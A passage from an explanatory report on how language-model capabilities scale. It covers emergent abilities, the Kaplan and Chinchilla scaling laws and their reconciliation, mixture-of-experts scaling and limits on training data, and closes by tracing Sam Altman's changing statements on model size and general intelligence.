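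GPT-4's exact place within that range may not mean much. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take about 2. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 4 minutes to 15. Below about 2 minutes and above about 30, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the increase from 2 seconds to a couple of minutes is more reliable. By March 2026 the best model METR had tested had a horizon of about 12 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that models were still improving rapidly at skills relevant to AI research.

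The horizon grew about 120-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but not in proportion to the parameter count. From GPT-2 to GPT-3, parameters rose 113-fold and the horizon rose 4.5-fold. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, total parameters rose a reported 10-fold and active parameters only 1.6-fold, while the horizon rose about 27-fold. Even if the estimates are off by a factor of two or three, something other than size must have caused much of the later increase.

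### Did new abilities appear suddenly?

On MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues found that three smaller versions of GPT-3, with up to 13 billion parameters, all scored about 25%, no better than guessing. The full-sized model scored 44%. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases from several companies' models. They call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. One example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and Brown and colleagues suspected that its design was the reason. But Google's PaLM, which has a similar design and 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance.

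If that is how scaling works, a larger model might acquire almost any ability without warning. That possibility excites people who hope scale will lead to general intelligence, but it alarms those who have to check a model for dangerous abilities before its release.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) offer a more mundane explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. Suppose that a model must produce a five-digit number, and that it gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is that probability to the fifth power:

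| Accuracy per digit | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |

The model's accuracy per digit rises by ten points at every step, but on the all-or-nothing score the model seems useless at first and then seems to improve suddenly. The jump would be sharper with a 20-digit answer, since a model with even 90% accuracy per digit would get the whole answer right only 12% of the time.

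Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, and most of the jump became a smooth rise. Many of the claimed emergent abilities came from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and they found that more than 92% of those appeared under two scoring methods. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only when the model ranks the right option first. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

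This explanation works well for arithmetic but less well for MMLU, where the answer is a single letter rather than several digits that must all be right. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On MMLU, a similar Chinese exam and school mathematics problems, every model stayed near chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and improved from there. The threshold remained when they scored the two exams with a smooth measure, the probability that the model gave to the right option. The value 2.2 is specific to their text and their way of splitting it into tokens, but the threshold itself is hard to dismiss as a product of harsh scoring.

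*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, a 2024 follow-up by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, explains part of why multiple-choice scores can be hard to forecast even when a model's general ability to predict text improves smoothly. Whether the model picks the right option depends on the probabilities it gives to the particular wrong options offered, and these don't change with scale in a simple way.

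*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that a score has to reflect mastery of the task as well as be mathematically convenient. A sum with four of its five digits correct is closer to right than one with none, but it is still useless to an accountant. The jump to fully correct answers is therefore real for users, even if a researcher with a finer measure could have predicted it.

Forecasts of what larger models will be able to do have had mixed success. OpenAI predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. But it also reported that larger models had been getting steadily worse at a test of judging past decisions, until GPT-4 got nearly everything right. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes several newer forecasting methods. One of them, PassUntil,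 has a small model attempt the same problem a huge number of times, so that researchers can measure a success rate that would otherwise look like zero. The survey also warns that the link between loss and ability can break down when a task differs from the training text.

The sudden jumps are therefore weak evidence that scale produces abilities that smaller models completely lack. Many disappear under finer scoring, and those that Du and colleagues found depend on loss, which developers can also lower without adding parameters.

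### Size was not all that changed

Size alone may not explain the gains across the GPT series, because OpenAI also changed the kind and amount of training text and gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 much more post-training than their predecessors. Post-training doesn't seem to explain the exam results, since OpenAI found that GPT-4's base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice questions and the finished model 74.0%. Better and longer pretraining could explain a great deal. LLaMA-13B, which Meta released in 2023, has a thirteenth of GPT-3's parameters and used about a quarter of the training compute, but it scored 47% on MMLU, compared with 44% for GPT-3. Du and colleagues attribute this to more training tokens and better filtering of the text.

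Comparisons within a single model family are much better evidence about the effect of parameters. Brown and colleagues trained all eight of their models on the same amount of text from the same mixture, so training compute differed only because the number of parameters did. Accuracy on two-digit addition rose from about 2% in the smallest model to 100% in the largest, so adding parameters can produce large gains by itself. But Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes performed about equally well at the same loss, whether they had reached it with more parameters or more text.

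## Why do more parameters help, and when do they stop paying?

More parameters help mainly because they lower the loss. Researchers estimate the size of the effect with a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs. The first influential law suggested that a developer with more computing power should use most of it to train a bigger model. A later law, which has held up better, suggests that GPT-3 was far too big for the amount of text OpenAI trained it on, and that adding parameters is a good use of computing power only when the amount of training text also increases.

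### A steady gain from each doubling

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out embeddings. When they gave a model plenty of text and trained it almost until it stopped improving, its loss followed a power law:

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ parameters)^0.076

Under a power law, multiplying the parameters by a given factor always reduces the loss by the same proportion. Doubling them multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, whether the model starts with a million or a billion. A tenfold increase cuts the loss by 16%. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of deviation from this trend, though they noted that it must flatten out before the loss reaches zero.

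"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found a law for the amount of training text similar to the one for parameters, with an exponent of 0.095. It also examined how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. Bigger models learned more from each token, so the best plan seemed to be to train a very large model and stop long before it had finished improving. The paper estimated that a developer with ten times the compute should use a model about 5.5 times bigger and only 1.8 times as many tokens.

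OpenAI built GPT-3 along these lines, and other companies followed. By early 2022 they had trained models with 178 billion, 280 billion and 530 billion parameters, each on roughly 300 billion tokens, the number Brown and colleagues had used for GPT-3. This was a long extrapolation, because GPT-3 has more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest model used to fit the scaling law.

### Chinchilla

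In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the exercise with more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* they fit the loss with this formula, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens:

loss = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^*α* + *B* ÷ *D*^*β*

*E* is the irreducible loss. The second term is the loss added by having only *N* parameters, since even a perfectly trained network of that size does worse than the ideal. The third is the loss added by stopping training after *D* tokens. Because the terms are separate, adding parameters cannot reduce the loss caused by too little text.

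Training compute is about 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens, so 1% more of either takes the same extra compute. The best split is therefore the one at which 1% more of either would lower the loss by the same amount. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated this split in three ways, and each time found that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a model should have about three times as many parameters and train on about three times as many tokens. Two of the methods also point to about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had 1.7.

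To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That took about as much compute as training its predecessor Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four. It also beat the model with 530 billion parameters on three of four common-sense tests.

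The comparison was imperfect. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with a better algorithm and a slightly different mixture of text, and because there was four times as much text, it was more likely to contain test questions. Hoffmann and colleagues also point out that they had only two comparable runs at this scale. Even so, these differences seem too minor to explain why a model a quarter of the size did so much better.

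### Why the two laws disagreed

The disagreement is over the exponent *a* in the rule that the best model size grows as compute^*a*. Kaplan and colleagues put it at 0.73, and Hoffmann and colleagues put it at about 0.5. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had timed this decline for runs of about 130 billion tokens, so a model they judged partway through looked worse than it would have after a shorter run with the decline timed to match.

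Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested that explanation and found it mostly wrong. They first reproduced the older law, then corrected one feature of the set-up at a time. These are their estimates of *a* on one of two datasets:

| Set-up | Exponent *a* |
|---|---|
| Close to that of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 |
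| Counting the output layer's computation | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning rate's decline to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size and learning rate for each model size, with no decline | 0.50 |

(The starting value is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.88 and then adjusted it for their choice of batch size, the amount of text in each training step.)

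Kaplan and colleagues trained every model with the same warm-up, an initial period of about 1.6 billion tokens in which the learning rate climbs from near zero. The best point to stop training a small model often came before the warm-up had ended, so small models needed more text than they should have. Larger models didn't have this problem, so the amount of text needed appeared to grow very little with model size.

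*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, by Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song, attributes most of the difference between the two laws to the decision by Kaplan and colleagues to leave embeddings out of the parameter count. Pearce and Song used Chinchilla's formula to simulate models of the sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had trained. When they counted parameters without embeddings, the exponent came out between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

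The two explanations overlap because GPT models reuse the embedding table as their output layer. Leaving the table out of the count also leaves out the output layer's computation, which is most of the total in the smallest networks. Pearce and Song disagree with Porian and colleagues about how much each mistake mattered, but both groups end up with Chinchilla's exponent. The advice to put most new compute into model size therefore resulted largely from experiments on small models, where details like these make a big difference.

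### GPT-3 as a worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues published the values *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the penalty for limited size is 406.4 ÷ (1.75 × 10¹¹)^0.34, or 0.06. The penalty for limited text is 410.7 ÷ (3 × 10¹¹)^0.28, or 0.25, four times as large.

These values turned out to be faulty. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of dots on a chart in the original paper, and found that the published formula fitted them badly. The formula also implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which conflicted with the original paper's other two methods. Rounding caused part of the problem, because cutting *β* from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the text penalty by about 13% at 100 billion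 tokens. The fitting software had also stopped before it found the best values, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. The corrected values are *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, *α* = 0.348 and *β* = 0.366, which imply about 20 tokens per parameter.

| For GPT-3 | Published fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.06 | 0.06 |
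| Penalty for limited text | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| Fall in loss from ten times the parameters | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Fall in loss from ten times the text | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The constants are specific to DeepMind's text and how DeepMind split it into tokens, so 2.01 isn't GPT-3's actual loss. Comparing the last two rows is more informative. Either change would multiply the training compute by ten, but on both fits, adding text lowers the loss more than twice as much as adding parameters. With only 300 billion tokens, even infinitely many parameters would lower GPT-3's loss by just 0.06, less than ten times the text would.

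Chinchilla's formula also predicts that each doubling of parameters cuts the loss by a smaller percentage than the last. With unlimited text, the published fit gives a cut of about 7% for a model with 100 million parameters, 4% for one with a billion, and 0.7% for one the size of GPT-3. The constant 5% that Kaplan and colleagues found is a fair summary of the sizes they tested, but their formula has no irreducible term, so it could not show that the percentage gains would shrink.

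With enough training text, adding parameters can again lower the loss more than adding text does. For a dense model with the 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens that SemiAnalysis reported for GPT-4, the corrected fit predicts that ten times the parameters would lower the loss by 0.028 and ten times the text by 0.019, assuming none of the text is repeated. GPT-3 had too little text for its size, but this model would have more than enough. Both gains are small because almost all the remaining loss is irreducible.

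### Newer fits

In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained about 1,000 models, using roughly 3 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, and found that the benefit of extra text depends on the size of the model. Chinchilla's formula assumes the benefit is the same at every size, while their formula, Farseer, lets it vary. They fitted Farseer to small models and used it to predict the results of larger or longer runs. Its prediction for a model with 25.1 billion parameters was off by 0.47%. Across all the test runs, its average error was 0.5%, compared with 2.7% for Chinchilla's formula refitted to the same data.

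Farseer also implies that the best number of tokens per parameter rises with compute. According to Li and colleagues, a ratio of 20 is about right only for budgets of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations, hundreds of times smaller than GPT-3's. If so, the case for adding text rather than parameters gets stronger as compute grows. But the fitted formula shouldn't be extrapolated too far, because its predicted error falls almost to zero as the parameter count grows without limit, which is impossible for real text.

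*Skaling* (2026) proposes another alternative to Chinchilla's formula, combining Chinchilla's exponents with the way Kaplan and colleagues linked model size and the amount of training text. On Farseer's data, its error in extrapolating to larger models was about two-thirds lower than that of Chinchilla's formula, but it was only slightly better on the most distant predictions.

The fitted constants depend as much on the choice of training runs as on the formula. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fits Chinchilla's formula to two sets of runs on Wikipedia text. One set gives *A* = 4.26 million and the other gives *A* = 239. If every run has a similar ratio of tokens to parameters, the two rise together and the fit can't separate their effects. It is therefore safer to rely on conclusions that hold across several fits, as the one about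 GPT-3 does, than on the value of any one constant.

There has also been some progress in explaining why loss follows a power law. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) derives the exponent for text from two measurable properties of language: how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the model gets more of the preceding text, and how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance. In this theory, more training text helps because it lets a model learn patterns that span longer passages. The predicted exponent matched that of real models without any adjustable constants. The theory does not explain why more parameters help.

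### Mixtures of experts

Because a mixture of experts can add parameters with little extra computation per token, it changes the question of whether parameters are worth buying.

Several groups have fitted scaling laws to mixtures of experts and agree that more parameters lower the loss even when most of them are inactive on any one token. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) compares models trained on the same number of tokens. Total parameters alone predicted the results with a fit of 0.926, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.641 for active parameters alone. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, found that for a given amount of training compute, models with more total parameters and fewer active ones had the lowest loss. Tencent's *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*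 (2025), based on 446 experiments, finds that the best share of parameters to activate shrinks as the total grows.

*Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) predicts that a model with 3.1% of its parameters active can be more than seven times as compute-efficient as a dense one. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that the developers of the Ling 2.0 models, which activate 3.5% of their parameters, confirmed the sevenfold gain in practice.

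Mixtures of experts need more text, however. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, worked out the best use of 10²² operations for different numbers of experts, with one expert active at a time:

| Experts per layer | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 18.8 billion | 88.6 billion | 4.7 |
| 8 | 14.4 billion | 115.8 billion | 8.0 |
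| 32 | 12.2 billion | 136.9 billion | 11.2 |

Even their dense model is far from 20 tokens per parameter, which shows how much that ratio depends on the text and the set-up. The trend down the table is more dependable than the individual numbers. It also helps explain a 2022 finding that mixtures of experts have an advantage only up to a certain size. That study kept the amount of text fixed. Ludziejewski and colleagues note that the advantage shrinks as models grow if the amount of text stays the same, but increases with more text.

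Recent models are trained on far more tokens per parameter. Trinity Large, an open model from the company Arcee, has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. It was pretrained on 17 trillion tokens, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026). That is about 1,300 tokens for each active parameter, or 43 for each parameter in total.

In a mixture of experts, memory and communication limit the parameter count before arithmetic does. Inactive parameters add little arithmetic, but the chips must store all the experts and pass tokens among themselves to reach the right ones. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) looked for the point where adding inactive parameters stops helping, using models with up to 79 billion parameters. When they counted only arithmetic, the predicted loss kept falling up to the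 sparsest design in their range, with 98.5% of parameters inactive. When they worked out how much training four real servers could complete in five days, a less sparse design had a loss 0.03 lower.

These experiments used models with at most a few billion active parameters, a small fraction of GPT-4's reported 280 billion, so they can't show how much GPT-4's inactive parameters helped.

### How much text is there?

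At 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model with 10 trillion parameters would need 200 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate 216 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations, about 600 times the compute GPT-4 reportedly took.

In a revision of *Will we run out of data?* (2022) with figures for 2024, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimate that the public web pages indexed by search engines contain about 510 trillion tokens of text. The range is wide, from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, because they had to infer the number of pages from Google's search results. Much of this text is of poor quality, and they think developers can use only 10% to 40% of it without hurting the model.

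Developers can train on the good text more than once. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments by Niklas Muennighoff and others suggesting that repetition can make a collection of text worth at most 3 to 15 times its size. They cap the multiplier at 5 because later passes add very little. After both adjustments, the stock is equivalent to about 400 trillion fresh tokens. The largest training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year, and at that rate they would reach this limit between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

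At 20 tokens per parameter, the adjusted stock of 400 trillion tokens would be enough to train a dense model with 20 trillion parameters, about eleven times GPT-4's reported total. Training it would take more than 2,000 times GPT-4's compute, so developers would probably run out of money and chips before they ran out of text. A dense model with 100 trillion parameters, the size once rumoured for GPT-4, would need 2,000 trillion tokens, five times the adjusted stock.

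The limit is closer for developers who use more than 20 tokens per parameter, as many now do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company that also has to pay to run its model has reason to make it smaller and train it for longer. Mixtures of experts also need more text than dense models, and *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that they overfit more when developers repeat text, meaning that they learn the details of the training text at the expense of predicting new text.

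Villalobos and colleagues suggest several ways around the shortage, including training on other kinds of data and on synthetic text, which AI models write. They estimate that the web's images are equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens and its video to about 1,350 trillion. Some models, such as Trinity Large, are already trained partly on synthetic text. But Chinchilla's formula treats every token as fresh human text, so it can't be used to estimate how much a synthetic token helps.

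### Lower loss does not guarantee better reasoning

Scaling laws predict loss very well, as OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 showed, but it is much harder to predict how a given fall in loss will affect a model's abilities.

The predicted losses of Chinchilla and Gopher differ by only 0.03 under the corrected formula and 0.06 under the published one, yet Chinchilla scored nearly eight points higher on MMLU. A 0.03 reduction in loss from ten times the parameters might therefore improve a model's abilities more than the small number suggests. It might also improve them less, since the same reduction can come from better grammar, more facts or sounder reasoning.

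How a mixture-of-experts model reaches a given loss can affect which tasks it does well. Abnar and colleagues compared models with the same loss but different shares of active parameters. The models did equally well on tests of language understanding and world knowledge, but those with fewer active parameters did worse on reading comprehension, which probably takes more reasoning. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) varied the number of experts while holding training compute fixed. As the total number of parameters grew, performance kept improving on tasks that depend on memory, but peaked and then declined on reasoning tasks.

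A plausible explanation is that a model can store facts in parameters it seldom uses, but its reasoning depends more on how much computation it does for each token. *MobileMoE* (2026) fits this explanation. Compared with models that had the same number of active parameters, its mixture-of-experts models gained most on knowledge and reading, and they still trailed a dense model with about twice as many active parameters on reasoning. If the explanation is right, adding inactive parameters makes a model more knowledgeable with little extra computation per token, but it is a poor way to improve reasoning.

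## What has Sam Altman said about size and general intelligence?

In 2023, Altman commented separately on model size and on general intelligence. At MIT in April, he said that the era of giant models was ending, referring to parameter counts. At Cambridge in November, he said that pushing language models further probably wouldn't produce general intelligence. He has since become much more optimistic about general intelligence, but he hasn't gone back to presenting parameters as the way to get there. The "scaling" he now defends is mostly spending more on computing power and data.

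### The MIT remark

A month after GPT-4's release, Altman told an MIT event that he thought "we're at the end of the era" of "giant, giant models" and added, "We'll make them better in other ways" (AIwire, *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models*, 2023).

Altman complained of "way too much focus on parameter count" and compared it to the race between chipmakers in the 1990s and 2000s to advertise the most gigahertz. Gigahertz measure a chip's clock speed, the number of cycles it completes each second, but a chip's speed also depends on how much it does in each cycle. According to The Decoder's *Large language models*, he said that the chips in today's phones are much more powerful than those older processors, and hardly anyone cares about their clock speed.

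Altman said that "maybe parameter count will trend up for sure", which is hard to parse but clearly leaves room for larger models. Meyer (2023) reports in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* that Altman wanted OpenAI to focus on "rapidly increasing capability", ideally with fewer parameters or with several smaller models working together.

If the reports that GPT-4 is a mixture of experts are right, Altman, who knew its design, may have been describing a change that OpenAI had already made.

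Altman's remark implies that parameter count is a poor measure of a model and that making models far bigger was no longer the best way to improve them. He could believe both and still think that more parameters help. According to reports from mid-2023, he said the scaling laws still held. That is also consistent with the remark, since the laws can hold even if the next increase in size becomes too expensive.

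### How people read it at the time

Most commentators thought the real reason was money. VentureBeat pointed to the price of Nvidia's H100 chips, up to $30,603 each, and to months-long waits for chips even at the largest cloud companies, though it acknowledged that Altman hadn't given cost as his reason. Kundu's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* reports that when Altman was asked at the same event whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train, he said it had cost more. *Wired* reported that he also said there were physical limits to how many data centres OpenAI could build and how quickly.

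Aidan Gomez, who runs the rival AI company Cohere, disagreed that a chip shortage was behind the remark. He told VentureBeat that it reflected a technical finding of the past year, that "we may have made models larger than necessary". This fits DeepMind's Chinchilla results from the year before. The two explanations are compatible, because a developer short of chips has more reason not to waste them on parameters.

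Altman's quoted words concern only the size of models, not data or computing power, and they allow for parameter counts to rise. Other readings went well beyond what he had said. AIwire reported that some people took him to mean that GPT-4 might be the last big advance. Futurism suggested that the age of simply scaling up AI might be over, and VentureBeat described the ending era as one of "unlimited data, computing and model size". Kundu expected future models to improve despite having far fewer parameters.

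### The Cambridge answer

When Altman accepted the Hawking Fellowship at Cambridge on behalf of OpenAI's team on 1 November 2023, a student asked him whether further scaling of language models would lead to AGI. His reply began, "I think we need another breakthrough." The Decoder's *Sam Altman on AGI* has the fullest version of his answer.

He went on to say that OpenAI could and should push language models "quite a lot" further, and that the peak of this approach was "still pretty far away". He said that pushing them "super far" might make "all this other stuff" emerge, but he didn't think that pushing them "within reason" would do something he viewed as "critical to a general intelligence".

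He then described the missing ability, switching to the word "superintelligence". In his view, a system that can't discover new physics isn't a superintelligence. He said of teaching a model to "clone the behavior of humans and human text", "I don't think that's going ..." OpenAI's "next quest", he said, was to work out what it would have to add to a language model to make a system that could "go discover new physics".

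Altman denied that scale alone is enough for general intelligence, with two qualifications. By saying "within reason", he conceded that an absurdly large model might do it, so his claim is about what developers can afford. His objection was to learning by imitation, which describes pretraining, and he left open what a language model might achieve if developers also trained it in some other way.

The physics test is also a strange test of general intelligence, because very few people have ever discovered new physics. A machine could match a skilled adult at nearly every kind of intellectual work without doing so. Such a machine could be an Expert or even a Virtuoso by the levels of Morris and colleagues. Altman's argument is therefore stronger as a case against reaching superintelligence than against reaching AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines in terms of economically valuable work.

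Two well-known critics took Altman to have come around to their view. Gary Marcus, who had argued in 2022 that deep learning was about to hit a wall, paraphrased his answer as "Deep learning is hitting a wall". Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, took it to mean that scaling up models of this kind was bringing diminishing returns. Altman had said neither, and he thought the current approach was still far from its peak. According to Hermiston Herald's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says that ChatGPT is not the way* (2023), Marcus also replied that the sooner "we stop climbing the hill we are on" the better, but Altman intended to continue with the current approach while looking for another.

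### From "no wall" to the logarithm of resources

A year later Altman seemed to be arguing the opposite. *AI Quotation of the Year* (O'Toole, 2024) records that he posted "there is no wall" on X on 14 November 2024. The post followed a report in *The Information* that OpenAI's next model was only moderately better than GPT-4, and that the improvement was smaller than between earlier models. Business Insider linked the post to Altman's earlier suggestion that scaling laws were preordained.

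Altman's short post doesn't say what would keep progress going, so it commits him to little. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* noted that OpenAI was trying to speed up progress partly through o1, its first reasoning model. A reasoning model learns by reinforcement as well as imitation, and it uses more computing power when it answers. If progress was to come from reasoning models, "no wall" could be true even if progress from pretraining had slowed.

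Altman's position changed most in *Reflections*, a post on his personal blog that VentureBeat (2025) dates to 5 January 2025. He wrote that OpenAI was now "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Fourteen months earlier, he had said that AGI needed another breakthrough. He doesn't mention parameters in the post or say whether he thought the breakthrough had arrived, but he opens by saying that OpenAI had moved to "the next paradigm of models that can do complex reasoning", which suggests he thought it had.

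A month later he set out what he now meant by scale. According to Altman's *Three Observations* (2025), a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". As a formula, with *k* as a constant, that is

intelligence ≈ *k* × log(resources)

The resources are chiefly training compute, data and inference compute (the computing power a model uses when it answers). Parameters aren't on the list and matter only indirectly, as one of the things a developer can use training compute for.

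If intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, every tenfold increase in resources brings the same gain. Going from $1 billion to $10 billion would add as much intelligence as going from $10 billion to $100 billion, though the second step costs ten times as much. Such spending can pay off indefinitely only if the value of each gain grows about as fast as its cost. Altman says the economic value of steadily rising intelligence is "super-exponential", and he concludes that there is no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. The whole case for spending depends on this claim about value, and Altman gives no figures for it in the essay.

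The formula is also less precise than it looks, because Altman never says in what units he is measuring intelligence. Almost any quantity that rises with spending can be made to follow a logarithm if one is free to choose the scale. Altman cites scaling laws as accurate over many orders of magnitude, but the scaling laws for language models predict loss rather than intelligence.

### What GPT-5 still lacked

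At a briefing before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Altman called it "clearly a model that is generally intelligent" but said that by most people's definition of AGI "we're still missing something quite important, or many things quite important". His main example, quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman*, was that GPT-5 doesn't keep learning from what it comes across after release. Semafor reported from the same briefing that he still considered GPT-5 a significant step towards AGI.

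Adding parameters wouldn't obviously fix this, because a larger network whose parameters stay fixed after training has the same limitation, however much it knows. The missing ability is close to what Chollet means by intelligence. It has little to do with new physics, so Altman had changed his account of what was missing since Cambridge.

The same week, Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term" (Sun, 2025, *OpenAI CEO Says 'AGI' Term Losing Relevance*). SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* says that in a September 2025 conversation with the physicist David Deutsch, he suggested that language models like GPT might solve quantum gravity, a problem about a century old, within a few years. In 2023, he had used new physics as his example of what language models would not reach by imitating people.

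### His statements in 2026

In February 2026 Altman told Stanford students that sophomores would "graduate into a world with AGI in it". The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) reports that he also recalled OpenAI's early bet that more compute and larger models would keep producing new abilities. He said GPT-2 first made it clear that the bet was right. His remarks about model size described OpenAI's early years.

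About a month later he said in another talk, "I bet there is another new architecture to find", one that would improve on transformers as much as they improved on LSTMs, the type of network that language models used before. Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* presents this as a retreat from the confidence of January 2025. The quoted words don't support that. Altman bet that a much better design exists and advised people to look for it, but he didn't say that AGI depends on finding it.

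At Stanford again in mid-2026, Altman said that "betting against LLMs scaling at this point feels quite misguided". His evidence was that an OpenAI model had disproved a mathematical conjecture, which he took to show that language models could find new knowledge. He added that on very long tasks requiring good judgment they "seem much worse than people", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. The disproof counts against the idea that these systems can only repeat what people have written, though it isn't new physics.

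By late 2026 Altman was worried about too much progress. On 30 November he and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Under the plan, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

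Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ". A limit based on perplexity wouldn't depend on parameter count, since a small model that predicts text well would reach it before a large one that predicts badly. Using skill at predicting text to judge how near superintelligence is also doesn't fit well with Altman's earlier answer at Cambridge, where he said that learning to copy human text wouldn't lead to superintelligence.

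### Did he change his mind?

Altman doesn't seem to have changed his mind about parameters since April 2023. He doesn't return to parameter count as a goal or a measure in any of his later statements.

Altman clearly changed his mind about whether OpenAI's methods lead to general intelligence, but by less than the quotations suggest, because the meanings of two terms also changed. In 2023 "language model" mostly meant a network trained to imitate text. By 2026 it included reasoning models, whose extra training was arguably the kind of addition he had asked for at Cambridge. His standard for AGI also changed, from discovering physics to handling "increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields", in the words of "Three Observations". Someone could consistently believe that imitation alone won't produce a great physicist and that imitation plus reinforcement learning will produce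 a capable colleague.

Altman's confidence in January about how to build AGI is still hard to reconcile with his view in August that "many things quite important" were missing. The two would be consistent if OpenAI already knew how to supply what was missing, but Altman didn't claim that it knew how to make a model learn continuously.

### What he stood to gain

Altman had a commercial reason for nearly all of these positions. In April 2023, it was convenient to say that size no longer mattered, because OpenAI had just withheld GPT-4's size, chips were scarce, and a widely signed open letter was calling for a pause on more advanced models. His later optimism suited a company that needed enormous investment. The Stanford Daily cites a Reuters report that OpenAI expected to burn through about $115 billion by 2029, and *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg,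 2025) reports that Altman expected the company to spend trillions of dollars on data centres.

According to Windows Central, Microsoft stood to lose access to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. "Three Observations" says in a footnote that its use of the term doesn't alter OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft.

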